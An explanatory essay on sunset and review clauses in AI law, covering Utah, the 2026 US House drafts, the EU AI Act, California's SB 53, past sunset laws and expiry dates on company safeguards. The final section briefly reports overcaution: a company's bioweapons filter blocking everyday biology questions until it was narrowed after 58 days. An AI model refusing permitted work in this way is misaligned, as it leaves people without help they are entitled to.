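Legislators can have good evidence about a rule and still never act on it. A sunset clause makes that harder, because the rule ends on a set date unless they vote to keep it. Utah put one in its first AI law in 2024, and a draft federal law had several in 2026. A review clause only requires someone to study the rule and usually write a report, and the rule stays in force whatever the findings.

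### How an expiry date changes the vote

Opponents of an ordinary state law generally need the agreement of both houses of the legislature and the governor to repeal it. A sunset clause shifts that burden to the law's supporters, who need the same agreement to keep it past its expiry date.

Suppose each house and the governor independently have a 70% chance of favouring a rule. Without a sunset clause, the rule ends only if all three oppose it, so its chance of survival is about 97% (1 − 0.3³). With a sunset clause, it survives only if all three favour it, so the chance falls to about 34% (0.7³) with the same level of support. The real difference is usually smaller, because one party often controls all three and politicians make deals.

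The legal scholar Jacob Gersen defended expiry dates in *Temporary Legislation* (2007). He argued that they let legislators decide once with little information and again when they know more, which is especially useful for newly recognised risks. AI seems to fit that description. But the second decision will be better informed only if somebody collects evidence in the meantime.

### Utah's AI law

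The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2024) created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and a "learning laboratory", a state programme for studying AI and how to regulate it. It also required some businesses to tell customers when they were dealing with generative AI. The law took effect in May 2024, with a repeal date of 1 May 2025.

Utah put an expiry date on the office that studies AI rules, but apparently not on the disclosure rule that businesses had to follow. The state's list of repeal dates, reprinted in the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Revisions* (2025), includes the chapter containing the office and the laboratory, but not the chapter containing the disclosure rule. *Chatbots in Check*, a summary by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, instead describes the whole act as due to expire.

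The duty changed anyway. The Salt Lake Tribune's *Utah lawmaker looks to rollback ‘onerous’ AI regulation for these businesses* (2025) reported in February that Senator Kirk Cullimore, who had sponsored the law, thought it went too far and was too onerous for some small businesses. A committee backed his bill to narrow the duty 5–0, according to its letter to the Utah State Senate (2025). Ten days later he introduced a separate bill to extend the repeal date, and that bill cleared the legislature by 7 March, according to LegiPlex's *Utah 2025 Regular Session*. The repeal date for the office and laboratory is now 1 July 2027.

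The table compares the original duty, as the law firm Davis Polk described it in *Utah scales back reach of generative AI consumer protection law*, with the version in the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Amendments* (2025).

| | 2024 | Since May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed professionals, such as accountants and nurses | Disclose at the start of any customer interaction | Disclose at the start of high-risk interactions only |
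| Other businesses | Disclose if a customer asks | Disclose if a customer asks clearly and unambiguously |
| Anyone whose AI identifies itself at the start and throughout | No special protection | Safe from enforcement of the disclosure duty |

An interaction is high-risk if the AI collects sensitive information, such as health or financial data, or gives personal advice that someone could reasonably rely on for an important decision. An accountant's chatbot that gives financial advice has to disclose that it is an AI, but one that only books appointments probably no longer does.

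That change may well be sensible, since few people are harmed by mistaking a booking system for a receptionist. But the legislature had little evidence about how the original duty had worked. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had opened only in May 2024 and had spent its first months on mental health chatbots. In its *2024 Year-end Accountability Report* (2024), the office told legislators that about 5% of Utah's therapists reported harm to clients from AI, but it gave no figures on how many businesses were disclosing their use of AI, what this cost them or whether customers noticed.

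According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Work* page, the office's research has since informed two other laws, one in 2025 on mental health chatbots and one in 2026 on deepfakes and the labelling of digital content. Its current topics are healthcare, liability and AI agents. The page doesn't list the disclosure duty as a topic for any year, although the laboratory's purposes under the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024) include evaluating current regulation.

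The Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026) rewrote the laboratory's rules but did not change its expiry date. It removed a requirement that the office set benchmarks with participating companies and assess the results. The office must still report its findings and outcomes to a legislative committee by 30 November each year.

Utah also puts expiry dates on exemptions. The office can sign an agreement that lets a company use AI despite a state rule that would block it. JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* describes three such agreements, which cover a mental health app that schools can offer teenagers, the diagnosis of dental conditions, and prescription refills. An agreement lasts up to 12 months, and since 2026 the office can extend it twice instead of once. Without an extension, the exemption ends and the ordinary rule applies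 again. This is a good use of an expiry date because the company wants an extension and so has a reason to produce evidence for one.

If the legislature does nothing before July 2027, the disclosure duty will stay in force and the office best placed to evaluate it will close.

### The federal texts of 2026

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* is a U.S. House of Representatives discussion draft from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. In the 2 June version, four main parts would expire three years after enactment: the legal basis for CAISI, the government's AI testing centre; the duty of large developers to publish safety frameworks; compulsory outside audits of those developers; and a ban on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models.

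The draft's three-year term would have left little time to learn. If Congress had passed it on 1 January 2027, developers would have had until January 2028 to publish their frameworks and hire auditors. Audits every six months would then have allowed about four rounds before the law expired in January 2030. CAISI's director would also have had to recommend yearly updates to the definitions of who the law covers. The first recommendations would have been due in January 2028, before there was much experience to base them on, so Congress would have relied mostly on those of January 2029.

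The Cato Institute, a think tank that usually favours less regulation, liked much of the draft but objected to the expiry dates. It warned that they would expose a complex system to "volatile political winds".

However, the draft gave both sides a reason to negotiate a renewal. On the same day, safety advocates would have lost the audits, and companies that wanted to avoid a different law in each state would have lost the ban on state rules. If Congress had deadlocked, the states could have regulated model development again.

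Seven weeks later, Obernolte's next text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), dropped the three-year limits. Its duties on developers have no expiry date, and neither does its ban on state rules, which covers transparency, audits and incident reporting related to catastrophic risks. If the duties proved too weak, the states couldn't strengthen them while Congress debated changes.

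The bill does require the Commerce Department to re-examine its rules for safety frameworks every year and the thresholds for coverage every two years. But the department could only raise the thresholds, which are based on revenue, spending and the computing power used to train a model. Raising them makes sense as computing gets cheaper, because otherwise the law would cover more and more ordinary models. However, more efficient training methods could make a lower threshold necessary. The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If training became ten times as efficient, a developer could match the abilities of a model at that threshold with 10²⁵ operations and escape the law. The department could notice this in its review, but only Congress could lower the threshold.

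The bill keeps expiry dates for emergency orders. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, at first for no more than 45 days. After the developer had a chance to request a hearing, a final order could last 90 days. The secretary could renew it any number of times, but each renewal would need a new written finding based on the facts at that time.

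These limits wouldn't have shortened the June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which lasted only 18 days. The bill's rules for lifting orders would have mattered more. Every emergency order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, and the secretary would have to lift it once the developer met them. Members of Congress had asked in June what those conditions were. Congress doesn't appear to have passed either text by early December.

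### Reviews in the EU and California

The EU's AI Act has no general expiry date, but Article 112 of the 2024 text requires regular reviews. The European Commission must check every year whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses. By August 2028 it must report on several parts of the Act, including how well its supervision system works, and by August 2029 on the Act as a whole. It must repeat both reports every four years.

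Neither of the large reports is due yet, but the EU has already amended the Act under political pressure and after a public scandal.

Under the EU AI Act, the Commission's power to update the list of high-risk uses lasts five years but renews automatically unless the European Parliament or the member states object. This prevents the power from lapsing by accident, but it also means that nobody has to justify keeping it.

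California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Each year, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of the models and developers the law covers, but the legislature doesn't have to vote on the recommendations. The first are due by 1 January 2027, a year after the law took effect.

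| | What expires | What somebody has to review |
|---|---|---|
| Utah | AI office and learning laboratory, July 2027 | The laboratory's findings, every year |
| Great American AI Act draft | Testing centre, frameworks, audits and ban on state rules, after three years | Definitions, every year from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act bill | Emergency orders, after 45 or 90 days | Framework rules every year, thresholds every two years |
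| EU AI Act | None of the main duties | Bans and high-risk uses every year, whole Act by August 2029 |
| California's SB 53 | Nothing | Definitions, every year from 2027 |

### What happened to older sunset laws

Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and about 35 other US states followed within five years. These laws mostly applied to agencies and licensing boards, which would close on a set date unless the legislature renewed them after a review. About a dozen states later dropped or suspended the process, partly because the reviews took a lot of work and closed few important agencies.

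Texas kept its system, and since 1977 its legislature has abolished roughly 40 agencies and merged or transferred about 50 more, according to the state's sunset commission. About 130 agencies are subject to review, usually every 12 years, so most reviews end in renewal. The legislature often changes an agency's powers when renewing it, and a count of closures doesn't include those corrections.

Congress passed the Patriot Act weeks after the attacks of September 2001 and set 16 of the act's surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. After two short extensions, it made 14 of them permanent in 2006. It kept expiry dates on the other two, which covered orders for business records and wiretaps that follow a suspect from phone to phone, and renewed both several times.

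In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed that the agency was using the business records provision to collect data on most Americans' phone calls. Congress had renewed the provision several times while the public knew nothing about this use. When it came up for renewal again in 2015, Congress let it lapse briefly, then restored it and banned bulk collection. In March 2020 Congress failed to agree on another renewal, and both provisions lapsed.

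The expiry date achieved little until outsiders had the evidence. It then helped them, because the programme's supporters couldn't keep it going just by preventing a vote. An expiry date in an AI law could also achieve little if companies show their audit results only to regulators, because legislators would vote on renewal without knowing much about what the law had done.

But surveillance powers may be a poor guide to how often AI rules would survive. Intelligence agencies wanted those powers and could warn Congress about the danger of losing them. The companies that must obey an AI safety rule would often be glad to see it go, while most of the people it protects wouldn't know it was about to expire.

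A closer comparison is a US programme that required plants with dangerous chemicals to guard against theft and attack by terrorists. Congress set it up as a temporary programme and extended it several times. In July 2023 the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 for another extension, but one senator blocked a quick vote in the Senate and the programme lapsed. Two years later, Congress still hadn't restored it.

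### Objections and replies

Critics of sunset clauses complain that legislators renew bad rules without much thought and let good ones lapse by accident. The Patriot Act is an example of the first problem, and the chemical programme is an example of the second. Whether a rule survives may depend more on who wants it than on how well it works.

Expiry dates also give politicians something to bargain with. In 2017 the Texas legislature ended its regular session without extending five licensing boards, including the one that licenses doctors. The lieutenant governor had held up the extension to force a special session on other matters, including a bill about transgender people's use of bathrooms. The threat to close the boards was unrelated to how well they worked, and they survived.

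A legislature can soften the effect of an expiry date. It could give a rule a single automatic extension of six months if no vote takes place, or it could require a vote on the rule but leave it in force if the vote fails. The second option is close to a review clause, except that legislators have to take a public position. It would suit rules against catastrophic harm, where a lapse could be much worse than a few more years of unnecessary cost. An ordinary sunset clause suits exemptions and emergency orders better, since their expiry restores the normal rules.

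Businesses also object that they can't plan around a rule that may expire. Suppose a company can build a good compliance system for $3 million. That works out to $300,000 a year if the rule lasts ten years, but $1.5 million a year if it lasts two. For a two-year rule, the company will probably choose something cheaper and worse, and legislators reviewing the rule would then be judging it by half-hearted compliance.

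Uncertainty can also harm a law's beneficiaries. A 2015 law protects US companies from some lawsuits when they share information about cyberattacks. It expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress revived it about six weeks later, but only temporarily. The June 2026 draft would have extended this law to 2035, as the Cato Institute noted, while giving its own main AI provisions only three years.

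Supporters of expiry dates can answer that permanent laws aren't very predictable either. Colorado and the EU both changed the main duties of their AI laws shortly before companies had to comply, whereas a company knows years ahead when a sunset clause will take effect. The point is fair, but companies could still spend money complying with a rule that soon expires. A term of five or six years would leave more time to recover that cost and to collect evidence.

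### Expiry dates on company safeguards

None of the company safeguards described so far came with an expiry date. The closest equivalents, such as OpenAI's seven-day suspension for organisations that send too much suspicious traffic, apply to customers. Companies review their safety frameworks, but a framework stays in force until the company replaces it.

Companies have a good reason to avoid expiry dates on the most important safeguards, because a bioweapons filter shouldn't switch off when a manager misses a deadline. But a company could put the date on the filter's safety margin instead of the whole filter. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, for example, it could have promised to stop blocking everyday biology questions after 90 days unless a named executive published reasons for continuing.

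That promise would have made no difference to everyday biology questions, because Anthropic narrowed the filter after 58 days. It would matter more for blocks that affect a few specialists with little public influence. The executive might approve every extension, much as Congress kept renewing surveillance powers. To limit this, the company could require each extension to include the filter's latest error rates in the affected field. Blocked users would then at least know whether the company had reviewed the rule and decided to keep it, or had left it in place without review.
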